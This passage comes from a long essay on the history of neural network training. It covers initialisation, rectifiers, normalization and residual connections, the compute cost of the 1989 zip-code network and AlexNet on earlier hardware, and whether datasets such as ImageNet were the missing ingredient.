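LeCun and three colleagues had already published part of this recipe in 1998. They recommended starting weights with a variance of 1/n, which is the condition for the upward signal, and they also warned against the sigmoid. The weaker heuristic was still common twelve years later.

Rectified linear units need initial weights of a different scale because they set about half of the sums to zero, which halves the average squared signal at each layer. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft compensated by doubling the variance of the weights to 2/n. A 30-layer network learned with these weights but did not learn with Glorot and Bengio's. The 30-layer network was still less accurate than a 14-layer one, so the extra layers were not yet useful.

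### Rectifiers and momentum

The rectified linear unit computes f(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 for every positive sum, so an active unit passes the signal down without shrinking it. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the sigmoid had been popular because it resembles a neuron that fires either fully or not at all. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared rectifiers with tanh in their paper on AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. A small convolutional network with rectifiers reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 about six times faster than the same network with tanh. That is a compute-equivalent gain (the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given performance) of about six.

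Rectifiers also made the 2006 method largely unnecessary. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) that deep rectifier networks could reach their best performance without unsupervised pretraining, given enough labelled data. But rectifiers were not essential either. *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Standard Logistic Activations is Feasible* (2017) argues that sigmoid networks train well if they start from suitable weights.

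Momentum changes the training steps and leaves the network alone. Instead of following the current gradient g only, the program keeps a running velocity v:

v ← μv − εg, w ← w + v

where ε is the learning rate and μ is a number just below 1. In a direction where the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their normal size, or a hundredfold for μ = 0.99. In directions where the gradient keeps changing sign, the steps mostly cancel. The method dates from the 1960s, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had used it in 1986. In 2013 Sutskever and three colleagues raised μ gradually to as much as 0.999 on deep autoencoders. On images of faces the training error fell from 36.4 without momentum to 7.7, close to the 7.5 of a much more complicated method that also uses the curvature of the error landscape. Badly initialised networks failed even with momentum, and well initialised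 ones did markedly worse without it, so someone who tried only one of the two changes could easily have dismissed it.

### Normalization and skipped layers

Good starting weights only guarantee a healthy signal at the start. Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced in 2015, corrects it throughout training. For each unit, the program takes the mean m and variance s² of the sums over the current small batch of examples and replaces each sum z with

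γ(z − m)/s + β

where γ and β are learned numbers that let the network choose another scale if it needs one. An image network on ImageNet reached its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. With sigmoid units the same design had never done better than guessing among 1,000 categories, but with normalization it reached 69.8%.

By then researchers could train networks with dozens of layers, but they found another problem. Kaiming He's group trained plain convolutional networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, using batch normalization and the new starting weights. The deeper network had the higher error, even on its training examples. It could have matched the shallow one by copying its 20 layers and having the others pass their input on unchanged, so a better solution existed and gradient descent failed to find it. Vanishing gradients were probably not the cause, because the group measured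 the gradients and found them normal in size.

Their remedy was the residual connection:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

A residual network adds each layer's input x to its output F(x), so a layer that has nothing to contribute only has to learn F = 0, which is easier than learning to copy its input. During backpropagation, each layer multiplies the gradient by 1 + F′ instead of F′, so the gradient doesn't vanish when F′ is tiny. Extra depth now reduced the error, which on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.8% with 20 layers to 7.0% with 56. Networks of up to 152 layers won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.6%.

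Researchers have since found several reasons why the connection works. *ANCRe* (2026), a study of where to place such connections, lists less noisy gradients and a smoother error landscape, as well as protection against vanishing and exploding gradients.

### Ten thousand plain layers

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, tested whether very deep networks need any of this special structure. They used tanh units without residual connections, batch normalization or the usual lowering of the learning rate during training, and changed only the starting weights.

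Their theory tracks a number χ, the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared size of the backward signal. The signal vanishes if χ is below 1 and explodes if χ is above 1, so the starting weights must make χ equal to 1. This is not enough for thousands of layers, because the signal can still grow in some directions and shrink in others, as it does with random weights of the right variance. They therefore used orthogonal weights, which, like a rotation, preserve the length of every input. Each filter also starts with weight only on its central pixel, because spreading the weights over neighbouring pixels would blur the image a little more at each layer.

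On digit recognition, a 4,000-layer network with ordinary random weights of the correct variance was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, while the same network with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000 steps. With the central-pixel version of orthogonal weights, 10,000-layer networks reached 99% on digits and 82% on CIFAR-10, and the number of passes through the data needed for training did not grow with depth.

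So overcoming vanishing gradients did not fundamentally require new hardware or a new architecture. The mathematics was also nearly within reach. Physicists had published a theory of a similar transition between order and chaos in random networks in 1988, and the method for constructing orthogonal filters builds on a 1994 paper about wavelets. But adding layers stopped improving accuracy after some tens or hundreds. Xiao and colleagues conclude that residual connections and batch normalization probably make the network itself better as well as easier to train. A researcher who had found Xiao's starting weights in 1994 would have had a way to train deep networks, but not to match the 2015 winner.

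### What the discoveries would have cost in 1990

The descriptions of the experiments are detailed enough to estimate how long they would have taken on earlier computers. The table gives estimates for the 1990 desktop from the first section, which performed about 4 million operations a second.

| Experiment | Operations | Time in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gradients of an untrained five-layer network on 300 images | 9 billion | 40 minutes |
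| Ioffe and Szegedy's small trial of batch normalization on digits, one run | 1.8 trillion | 5 or 6 days |
| Glorot and Bengio's shape task, one run | 1,500 trillion | 13 years |
| Networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, one run each | 8,000 trillion | 70 years |
| Xiao's 10,000-layer network, one pass through the digits | 26,000 trillion | 220 years |

A supercomputer would have been hundreds of times faster, though few people could have had one for months. By these figures, a researcher in 1990 could have diagnosed bad starting weights in an afternoon and tried batch normalization in a week. Rectifiers and momentum were already known, and a small network would have been enough to try them. Large amounts of compute were needed mainly to make the benefit of these refinements matter. The problem that residual connections fix in image networks, however, became obvious only after other refinements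 had made 56-layer networks trainable, and then only to someone who had the compute to train them.

Researchers may have taken so long to fix vanishing gradients because they had no reason to look for a solution. In 1990, even a deep network that trained perfectly would have been too slow to use on realistic photographs. Researchers also had little evidence that adding layers helped. Bengio and Lamblin's group point out that deep networks had generally performed no better than shallow ones, and often worse, but that people rarely published this because it was a negative result. Anyone who saw a deep network fail could blame local minima and go back to one hidden layer.

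But sequence researchers did have reason to study vanishing gradients. Their networks were deep whenever the sequences were long, and a network with 144 weights was enough to show the problem. Hochreiter identified the cause and devised his fixed-weight solution in 1991, using the computers of the time. Lack of motive therefore explains the delay much better for image networks than for recurrent ones. The solution may have been slow to reach image networks because image researchers did not see sequence research as relevant to their work.

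### Depth in large language models

Large language models use residual connections around every layer, and *mHC* (2025) observes that the connection has kept its original form for a decade. One drawback is that, in the usual design, the running sum x(l) keeps growing with depth, so each later layer changes it by a smaller fraction, and the deepest layers do little more than pass it on. Wenfang Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that nearly half the layers in some modern language models contribute less than expected.

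Hyper-connections, a 2024 proposal, replace the single running sum with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the rule for a constrained version, in a form that simplifies to

x(l+1) = H·x(l) + the layer's contribution

where x(l) now holds all the parallel sums and H is a table of mixing weights. In the original proposal nothing keeps H near the neutral value that a plain residual connection has. A mixing step that enlarges the signal by 10% would enlarge it about 300 times over 60 layers, and one that shrinks it by 10% would leave less than 1/500. *mHC* therefore requires the entries of H to be positive or zero and every row and column to add up to 1. Multiplying any number of such tables together gives another table with the same property, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal however many layers there are. This is the same repair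 as in 2010 and 2018, applied to the connections between layers instead of the starting weights.

Other researchers are changing which layers the connections join. *ANCRe* shows that the layout alone can change training speed by a factor exponential in depth, and *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* is one of several other redesigns from 2026. According to *mHC*, the instability of hyper-connections was a problem of large-scale training. A researcher with a small machine might therefore never have seen it, unlike the vanishing gradients that Hochreiter identified.

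## Computing power and the convolutional network, 1989 to 2012

Deep networks were hard to train before 2006, and convolutional networks were the main exception. LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained one with three hidden layers to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was a larger network of the same kind and took about seven million times as much calculation to train. Researchers have since tried old methods on faster machines and new methods on an old network, so convolutional networks are the best case for measuring how much of the delay slow computers caused.

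### Convolution and weight sharing

An ordinary layer connects each unit to every pixel of the image. A convolutional layer connects each unit to only a small patch, and units connected to different patches share the same weights. Suppose a row of pixels is 0 0 1 1 1 0 0, where 1 stands for ink, and the shared weights are −1 and +1. At each position along the row, the layer multiplies two neighboring pixels by these weights and adds the results, which gives 0 1 0 0 −1 0. The 1 marks where the ink starts and the −1 where it stops. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, both marks move with it.

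For images, the filter is a small square. The unit in row i and column j outputs

y(i, j) = f(b + Σ w(p, q) · x(i + p, j + q))

where x is the image, w is the filter, b is an adjustable constant, and the sum runs over all positions p, q in the filter. The sliding sum is a convolution, and the grid of outputs is a feature map. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, describe the process as scanning the image with a single neuron. A layer usually has several filters, each with its own map, and the next layer applies its filters to those maps to combine simple features into larger ones. Backpropagation works as usual, except that the gradient for a shared weight is the sum of its gradients at all positions.

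*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes the best-known early convolutional network. Its first layer had 12 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, which moved two pixels at a time over a 16-by-16 image and produced 12 maps of 8 by 8 units.

| Layer | Units | Connections | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 12 feature maps | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
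| Second, 12 smaller feature maps | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third, fully connected | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output, one unit per digit | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Convolution was already a way of coping with slow machines and small datasets. Connecting all 768 units of the first layer to every pixel would have taken about 197,000 connections. Small patches cut that number to a tenth, which reduced calculation because each connection requires a multiplication. Weight sharing saved almost no calculation, but it left only 1,068 numbers to learn, and a network with fewer weights needs fewer examples to learn them properly.

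### What the 1989 network cost

The training set was 7,291 digits from envelopes that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, with 23 passes through the set. The network then misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, or 5%.

The earlier rule of six operations per weight undercounts here, because each shared weight is used in many multiplications per image. Counting six operations per connection instead gives 6 × 64,660 × 23 × 7,291, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, lists a figure 23 times higher, 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP. By the lower count, the workstation averaged only about 250,000 useful operations a second.

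Running a trained network was much easier than training one. Le Cun's group put a similar network on a commercial signal-processing chip, where it classified more than 30 digits a second. The complete system, with a camera, processed 10 to 12 a second, mainly because resizing the images took so long. A board that Boser and Jackel helped build at the same laboratory in 1991 ran networks another 10 to 100 times faster. Slow computers made it time-consuming to train a larger network or try out variations, but they did not prevent anyone from using a digit reader in 1990.

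### Rerunning the 1989 network

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the zip code network in modern software. Training had originally taken three days, but it took about 90 seconds on his laptop, some 3,000 times faster. He then ran the refinement test described at the start, keeping the network almost the same size and changing how he trained it. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned his experiment into an exercise for students.

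| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Training time at 1989 speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 102 | 3 days |
| Re-run as described | 82 | 3 days |
| New error measure | 87 | 3 days |
| Also a new rule for the training steps | 72 | 3 days |
| Also shifted copies of the images | 43 | 8 days |
| Also dropout and rectifiers | 32 | 10 to 12 days |
| Seven times the data, no refinements | 54 | 3 months |
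| Seven times the data, with refinements | 24 | not reported |

The first change replaced the error measure. Training in 1989 minimised the squared difference between each of the network's ten outputs and a target of +1 or −1. Karpathy's version turned the outputs into probabilities and minimised the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right digit, which is now the standard choice. The second change was Adam, a 2014 method that adapts the step size for each weight. With both changes the network learned its training digits perfectly, but test errors fell only from 82 to 72. Gradient descent had already been working well enough, and the network's main weakness was memorising its examples.

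The next two changes dealt with that weakness. Shifting each image by up to one pixel gave the network new versions of the same digits. Dropout, which dates from 2012, switches off a random selection of units (here a quarter) at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Together the two changes cut the errors from 72 to 32. Replacing tanh with rectifiers made little difference by itself, unlike in the deeper networks of the previous section.

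Karpathy estimated that all the refinements together would have cut the error rate by about 60% and made training take almost four times as long. The steps that brought the network down to 32 errors would have taken about 27 days in total on the 1989 workstation. Failed attempts would have taken more time, but a laboratory that could spare the machine for a year could have tried dozens of variations. Slow hardware can hardly explain why dropout arrived 23 years after this network.

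The result with more data is harder to interpret because Karpathy also trained the network for longer. He used 50,000 digits instead of 7,291 and made 100 passes instead of 23, so the network saw about 30 times as many examples during training. The original workstation would have needed three months for this. Together, the extra data and compute reduced the errors from 82 to 54, a smaller improvement than the refinements produced with far less of both.

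Karpathy did not have the original digits, which appear to be lost, so he took replacements from the MNIST digits and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. He had to guess the starting weights and some of the connections, and he used a simpler training rule than the original. His baseline made fewer test errors than the 1989 network but more training errors, so the match is only approximate. Results on the postal digits may also have been harder to improve. In the companion experiment at Bell Laboratories, about half the test errors came from badly separated digits and another quarter from wrong labels. Better training would have fixed few of those errors.

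Chance alone can move a count of 82 by about nine in either direction, so the rise to 87 is not evidence of a real change, and the difference between 32 and 24 could also be chance. The fall from 82 to 32 is far too large to be chance, but Karpathy judged each change on the same test digits, which makes the final result look slightly better than it is.

The refinements improved the network at a task it already did about as well as any rival. Even with them, recognising objects in photographs would have required a much larger network. Karpathy tried a few more modern ideas without much success and concluded that, had he been working in 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

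### An old method on a graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, came close to testing whether more computing power was enough by itself. They trained plain networks without convolution, pretraining or momentum, using tanh units, ordinary random starting weights and backpropagation one example at a time. What was new was the size of the networks and the speed of training. The largest network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and they trained it on a graphics card.

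The network misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The best earlier results were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated convolutional systems. A network with only two hidden layers reached 0.49%, and one with nine narrower layers reached 0.44%, so extra depth without wide layers was not enough to reach 0.35%.

The best network took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card. The ordinary processor in the same computer was 40 times slower and would have needed 4,580 hours, or about 190 days. Cireşan's group estimated that processors were at least 20 times slower still when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST in the 1990s, so the same training would have taken over ten years then.

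Most of that time went into removing the last fraction of a percent of error. Their networks got below 1% error in under two hours on the card. The same training would have taken about three days on a 2010 processor and two months on one from the 1990s, so a patient researcher could have done it then.

The experiment also used a refinement that was not available in the 1990s. Before every pass, the program rotated, stretched and sheared the training digits and applied elastic distortions, which Patrice Simard and colleagues had introduced in 2003. Elastic distortions shift neighbouring pixels by smoothly varying random amounts to imitate the tremor of a hand. Because the network rarely saw the same image twice, it could have 12 million weights without memorising the training set. Distorting all 60,000 digits once took 93 seconds on an ordinary processor. It would have taken about half an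 hour on one 20 times slower, so a researcher in the 1990s could have tried it on a small network.

Simard's results weaken the case for compute. In 2003 his convolutional network reached an error rate of 0.40% with elastic distortions. The graphics card result seven years later was better by only five digits in 10,000, which could easily be chance. On this task, a better design had achieved nearly as much as a 40-fold increase in speed. Cireşan's group concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important" than progress in algorithms, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that enough compute could make up for a cruder design.

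### Programming the graphics card

Before 2007, anyone who wanted to use a graphics card for a neural network had to express the calculation as a series of drawing operations, which made programs difficult to write and debug. Two groups did this in 2005, one for two-layer networks and one for convolutional networks, and achieved modest gains in speed. NVIDIA's CUDA programming interface then let researchers write in a language similar to C. By 2009, a convolutional network could run about a hundred times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor.

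The alternatives to graphics cards were poor. Cireşan's group note that computers in a cluster took too long to exchange messages, and that the parallel instructions inside an ordinary processor could give at most a fourfold gain. The 50 megabytes of MNIST images were also too large for a processor's fast internal memory. LeCun (2019) writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools have both greatly influenced neural network research. Some of the delay in using graphics cards came from software, since cards fast enough to be useful existed a few years before most researchers could program them.

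A graphics card does not speed up every network. When Karpathy trained the 1989 network on an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-centre chip, training was slower than on his laptop. The network had only 1,000 units and trained on one example at a time, which left too little work to divide among the chip's thousands of arithmetic units. Someone who tested an early graphics card on a typical 1990s network might have concluded that the card was useless.

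### AlexNet's compute in 1997

AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Krizhevsky split the network between two gaming graphics cards because one did not have enough memory. The network used rectifiers and dropout, and he enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. Training took five to six days.

| | 1989 network | AlexNet | Ratio |
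|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million | 6,000 |
| Connections | 64,660 | about 725 million | 11,000 |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 |
| Passes through the images | 23 | about 90 | 4 |
| Training compute in FLOP | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 million |

The increase in compute is the product of the increases in connections, training images and passes through those images. The larger network accounts for most of it. The workstation used in 1989 would have needed about 59,000 years to train AlexNet at the speed of the original run.

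A computer that could have trained AlexNet in a few days existed fifteen years earlier. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, Intel's ASCI Red reached 1.068 trillion operations a second on a standard test in June 1997. At that speed, the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations needed to train AlexNet would take about 440,000 seconds, or five days. The two gaming cards that trained AlexNet averaged almost the same speed.

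Real programs run more slowly than the standard test. Warren, Salmon and colleagues (1997) report in *Pentium Pro inside* that their fastest gravity simulation on ASCI Red reached 635 billion operations a second, while a more elaborate one sustained 170 billion for over nine hours on part of the machine. At those speeds, training AlexNet would have taken between nine days and a month, if someone had written software to spread the work over thousands of processors.

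But ASCI Red was part of a programme to maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*. Vision researchers could not expect to get weeks of time on it for a method most of their colleagues ignored. A cluster of ordinary PCs was cheaper. Warren's group used one called Hyglac, which had a list price of just over $48,500 in September 1996, according to Linux Journal. The group put its price at about $50 for each million operations a second, which implies a speed of roughly one billion operations a second. AlexNet would have taken about 15 years to train on Hyglac, so a run that started in September 1996 would have ended in early 2012.

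At $50 per million operations a second, matching the speed of AlexNet's two graphics cards would have cost about $50 million. The cards cost around $600, by Epoch AI's estimate of $300 each. The price of that speed had therefore fallen about 80,000-fold in sixteen years, excluding the rest of the computer. University laboratories could not realistically afford computing power on this scale until shortly before 2012.

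Large companies had enough computing power to train AlexNet years before 2012. Epoch AI's list includes two language models from June 2007 that each took more compute than AlexNet. Google engineers built them by counting word sequences in a huge body of text, without a neural network. Another Google project, from July 2012, trained a neural network on unlabelled images with slightly more compute than AlexNet used, but it did not transform the field in the same way. Compute was not enough by itself, and at least one company could have trained a network like AlexNet five years earlier if it had known what to build.

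Researchers also used less compute than they could afford. LeNet-5, the most advanced convolutional network from LeCun's group in 1998, took 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP to train by Epoch AI's count. Hyglac could have performed that many operations in under an hour. Slow connections between its PCs would have wasted much of its speed, but a laboratory willing to wait a month could probably still have used a hundred times as much compute to train a network. One reason not to try was that a much larger network would have memorised the few labelled images available.

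### The case that hardware was the binding constraint

MIT FutureTech's 2026 article *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that hardware efficiency, meaning calculation per dollar rather than total dollars spent, has been the binding constraint on AI for 70 years. It points out that Claude Shannon described the statistical prediction of text in 1948, that Rosenblatt had his perceptron in 1957, and that people discovered backpropagation several times before it caught on. It also argues that more compute would have led to better algorithms and larger datasets sooner, because impressive results would have attracted researchers and money and shown which directions were promising.

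MIT FutureTech calculated what it would have cost to train a 2026 language model, which takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, on earlier machines. On ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 computer, which performed about 500 operations a second, training would have cost roughly $9 billion trillion in today's money. It would have cost $12 billion on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012, and it costs $105 million on rented chips in 2026. MIT FutureTech concludes that the cost fell 719 trillion-fold between 1946 and 2012 and only 114-fold after that.

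The first of those figures is a thousand times too high. Dividing $9 billion trillion by $12 billion gives 750 billion, and the unrounded inputs give 719 billion. The mistake affects the article's comparison of hardware efficiency with investment. The article assumes that investment grew 1.5-fold a year for 66 years, or about 420 billion-fold in total. With the corrected figure, hardware efficiency grew 1.7 times as much as investment, instead of the "almost 2,000x" in the article.

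With the correction, the comparison no longer seems to favour hardware efficiency, but the growth rate for investment is also doubtful. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before the deep learning era, or 1.5-fold a year, which is the same as MIT FutureTech's rate for investment. If MIT FutureTech took its rate from such a trend, the rate measures computation rather than spending. Compute would then have grown 420 billion-fold while its price fell 719 billion-fold, which would mean that spending on a notable training run barely changed in 66 years and that nearly all the growth came from cheaper hardware. This would support the article's view better than its own comparison does.

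A more serious problem is that the exercise sets aside the need for new algorithms and data by assuming that Shannon already has a finished design for a modern language model and all the text to train it. Only the cost of the calculation is left to estimate. In such an exercise, whichever requirement remains will look like the one limiting progress. Finding out whether algorithms were also holding the field back would require varying them too.

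Between 2012 and 2019, better designs and training methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 44. With the methods of 2019, training to that accuracy on Hyglac would have taken about four months instead of 15 years. A well-funded university laboratory could have managed that in the late 1990s. This rough comparison suggests that better knowledge could have made neural networks succeed a decade or more earlier, without faster hardware.

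MIT FutureTech could reply that nobody would have found those methods on the machines of the 1990s. This argument is strong for AlexNet-sized networks, because the most efficient design of 2019 came partly from an automated search that trained thousands of candidates. It is much weaker for dropout and shifted images, which helped in Karpathy's re-run of a network that an ordinary workstation could train in days. The laboratory with the PC cluster would still have needed a million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1996.

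## Datasets as the missing ingredient

Nobody could have trained AlexNet until people had labelled a million photographs. In 2016 the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of good training data had typically delayed AI's major advances more than a lack of algorithms had. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, he took six famous advances and counted how many years earlier each one's main algorithm and main dataset had appeared.

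| Advance | Algorithm | Lag in years | Dataset | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Text from Google's web and news pages | 0 |
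| IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and other sites | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognising objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program playing Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |

The averages are

- algorithms: (10 + 14 + 17 + 20 + 25 + 23)/6 = 109/6 ≈ 18.2 years
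- datasets: (3 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 2)/6 = 16/6 ≈ 2.7 years

Wissner-Gross hypothesized that useful algorithms often go unnoticed in the literature until a large, high-quality dataset reveals their usefulness. If so, prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs by a factor of ten.

### What a short lag can show

Wissner-Gross dated the two columns by different rules. He dated the algorithms from their first publication, although by his own account five of the six systems used a variant of the original. He dated some of the datasets from the version the system used. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, but dating Wikipedia from its opening in 2001 would make the lag ten years. Dating the algorithms by the version used would shorten their lags. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014, and DeepMind first published its deep version of Q-learning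 in 2013, so the lags would fall from 25 and 23 years to zero and two. The datasets in those two rows are four and two years old.

Breakthroughs would tend to use recent datasets even if a lack of data had never delayed them, because researchers switch to better datasets as they appear. If a better dataset came out every five years and everyone adopted it at once, a breakthrough at a random moment would use data that was two and a half years old on average, close to the figure Wissner-Gross found.

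The hardware was also new. Deep Blue used chess chips that IBM had improved since losing to Kasparov in 1996, and Watson ran on servers that had gone on sale a year before its victory. The same reasoning would therefore make hardware the limiting factor. A breakthrough has to wait for the last ingredient it needs, so a short lag between an ingredient and the breakthrough suggests that the ingredient came late, but others may have come just as late.

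In some cases the dataset may have followed the method. Google and IBM gathered text for systems they were already building, and a company doing that usually finishes collecting its data shortly before the system works.

All six cases are also successes. A fairer test would start from datasets and count how many led to a breakthrough. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a set of slides on the history of ImageNet, lists about twenty earlier image collections. One of them, TinyImages, had 80 million pictures in 2008, far more than ImageNet ever had. But the pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and at most a quarter of them matched their labels.

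### How ImageNet came about

ImageNet is the best evidence for Wissner-Gross's argument, because its makers did not build it for neural networks. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, started the project at Princeton in 2007. She had already made Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and had seen that programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. She took her categories from WordNet, a database begun in 1985 that sorts English words by meaning, so "husky" comes under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog".

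Li first planned to pay undergraduates to check pictures from the web. Her slides with Deng, then her doctoral student, give the estimate that ended this plan:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidate pictures × 3 checks ÷ 2 checks a second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

That is 19 years of nonstop work, or about 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. The team also considered having a program do part of the sorting, but the resulting dataset could have been no better than the best programs of the time. Then Li heard of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people are paid small amounts for short tasks. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries eventually took part.

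*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team collected and labelled its pictures. They entered each category's name and synonyms into several image search engines, then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Typically only about one result in ten was right, so they needed many candidates. At least ten workers then judged each picture in an initial sample from each category, and a program used their answers to calculate how reliable a given set of votes was for that category. Two votes in favour and none against made a picture 97% likely to show a cat but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat, so the team collected more votes per picture for harder categories. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were correct.

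The first release of ImageNet, in 2009, had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. By 2014 the dataset had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The annual ImageNet contest used only a small part of these. PASCAL VOC, the contest that inspired it, had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories in 2010.

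Few of Li's colleagues saw the point of ImageNet. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far". Olga Russakovsky, who later helped run the contest, recalls that building models brought prestige and that most people saw no intellectual interest in collecting data (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*). The 2009 conference gave ImageNet a poster instead of a talk.

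### Three years without a breakthrough

For a while ImageNet's sceptics seemed to be right. Entries using support vector machines, the leading method of the day, won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, thought the first winner was only slightly better than existing work and the second barely improved on the first. The number of entries fell from 35 to 29. The data had been public for three years when AlexNet won in 2012, so the data alone had not been enough.

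In the later contests, other improvements cut the error rate sharply while the training data stayed the same. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017. The 2012 figure is higher than the 15.3% given earlier because it covers only the networks that Krizhevsky trained on the contest's own pictures. He reached 15.3% by adding two networks pretrained on the whole of ImageNet, so using more than ten times as many pictures lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

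Faster machines account for part of the fall. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried to separate the causes using data on more than a hundred vision models. They estimate that better algorithms improved ImageNet accuracy as much as doubling compute every nine months would have. That is faster than the doubling about every 15 months implied by the 44-fold saving between 2012 and 2019 mentioned earlier.

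These results count against a newer and stronger version of the data thesis. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), Jack Morris ties four breakthroughs to four new sources of data: ImageNet for deep networks, web text for language models, human ratings for chatbots, and automatic checkers such as calculators for reasoning models. He argues that without AlexNet or the transformer, some other design would have learned the same things from the same data. His main example is a different type of language model that, after about a year of adjustments, matched a transformer trained on the same text. But both designs were recent and benefited from decades of refinements, whereas the methods of 2010 and 2017 got very different results on ImageNet.

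### Could someone have built it earlier?

Li's own assumptions suggest that a small, determined group could have labelled the contest's pictures, although Russakovsky and colleagues write that it could not. If one search result in ten is right, finding 1.2 million good pictures means checking 12 million candidates. Checking each one three times, at two checks a second, would take one person 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. Nobody could keep up that speed, but at a fifth of it, a dozen students could have finished in about a year. Li needed crowd workers for the full ImageNet of 15 million pictures, but she and Deng note that most work still relied on one million of them.

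The supply of photographs was a harder limit. Deng and colleagues could draw on a web where Flickr alone held more than three billion pictures. Google's image search opened in 2001 and Flickr in 2004, so someone with Li's conviction could have started perhaps four or five years before she did. In the mid-1990s there was no such supply, and a laboratory would have had to find prints of 1,000 kinds of object and scan them. Scanning 1.2 million prints at one a minute would have taken 20,000 hours, or ten working years. A government or a large company could have paid for that, but no one had shown that it would be worth the money.

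If ImageNet had existed in 2005, it would have been of little use to most laboratories. At the speeds Cireşan measured, training AlexNet on one ordinary processor from 2010 would have taken more than a year. Assuming steady progress between 1990 and 2010, processors in 2005 were about eight times slower, so the same run would have taken about ten years. Most entrants to an ImageNet competition would have trained support vector machines, as they did in 2010 and 2011, though a company with Google's machines could have done more.

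Graphics cards were useful without ImageNet, though not for photographs. In 2009, Hinton's group used them to train a speech recogniser on existing recordings, and the quality of the results surprised him. In vision, AlexNet had 60 million weights and would have memorised any of the earlier clean datasets. Even the small 1989 network made fewer errors when Karpathy trained it for longer on more digits.

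### Why data depends on hardware

ImageNet depended on cheap computing at every stage. People needed digital cameras and computers to put billions of photographs online, and the workers in 167 countries needed computers and internet connections too. The team also had to collect and store the candidate images, which numbered over 160 million according to Kris Yotam's wiki. At ImageNet's average size of about 400 by 350 pixels, and with tenfold compression, they would take up 6.7 trillion bytes. Downloading them over a 1.5-megabit line, a good connection for a university department in the mid-1990s, would have taken more than a year, and storing them would have required about 1,700 hard disks of four gigabytes, a decent size in 1996. Google's translation data also came from the web, as did the text that later trained language models.

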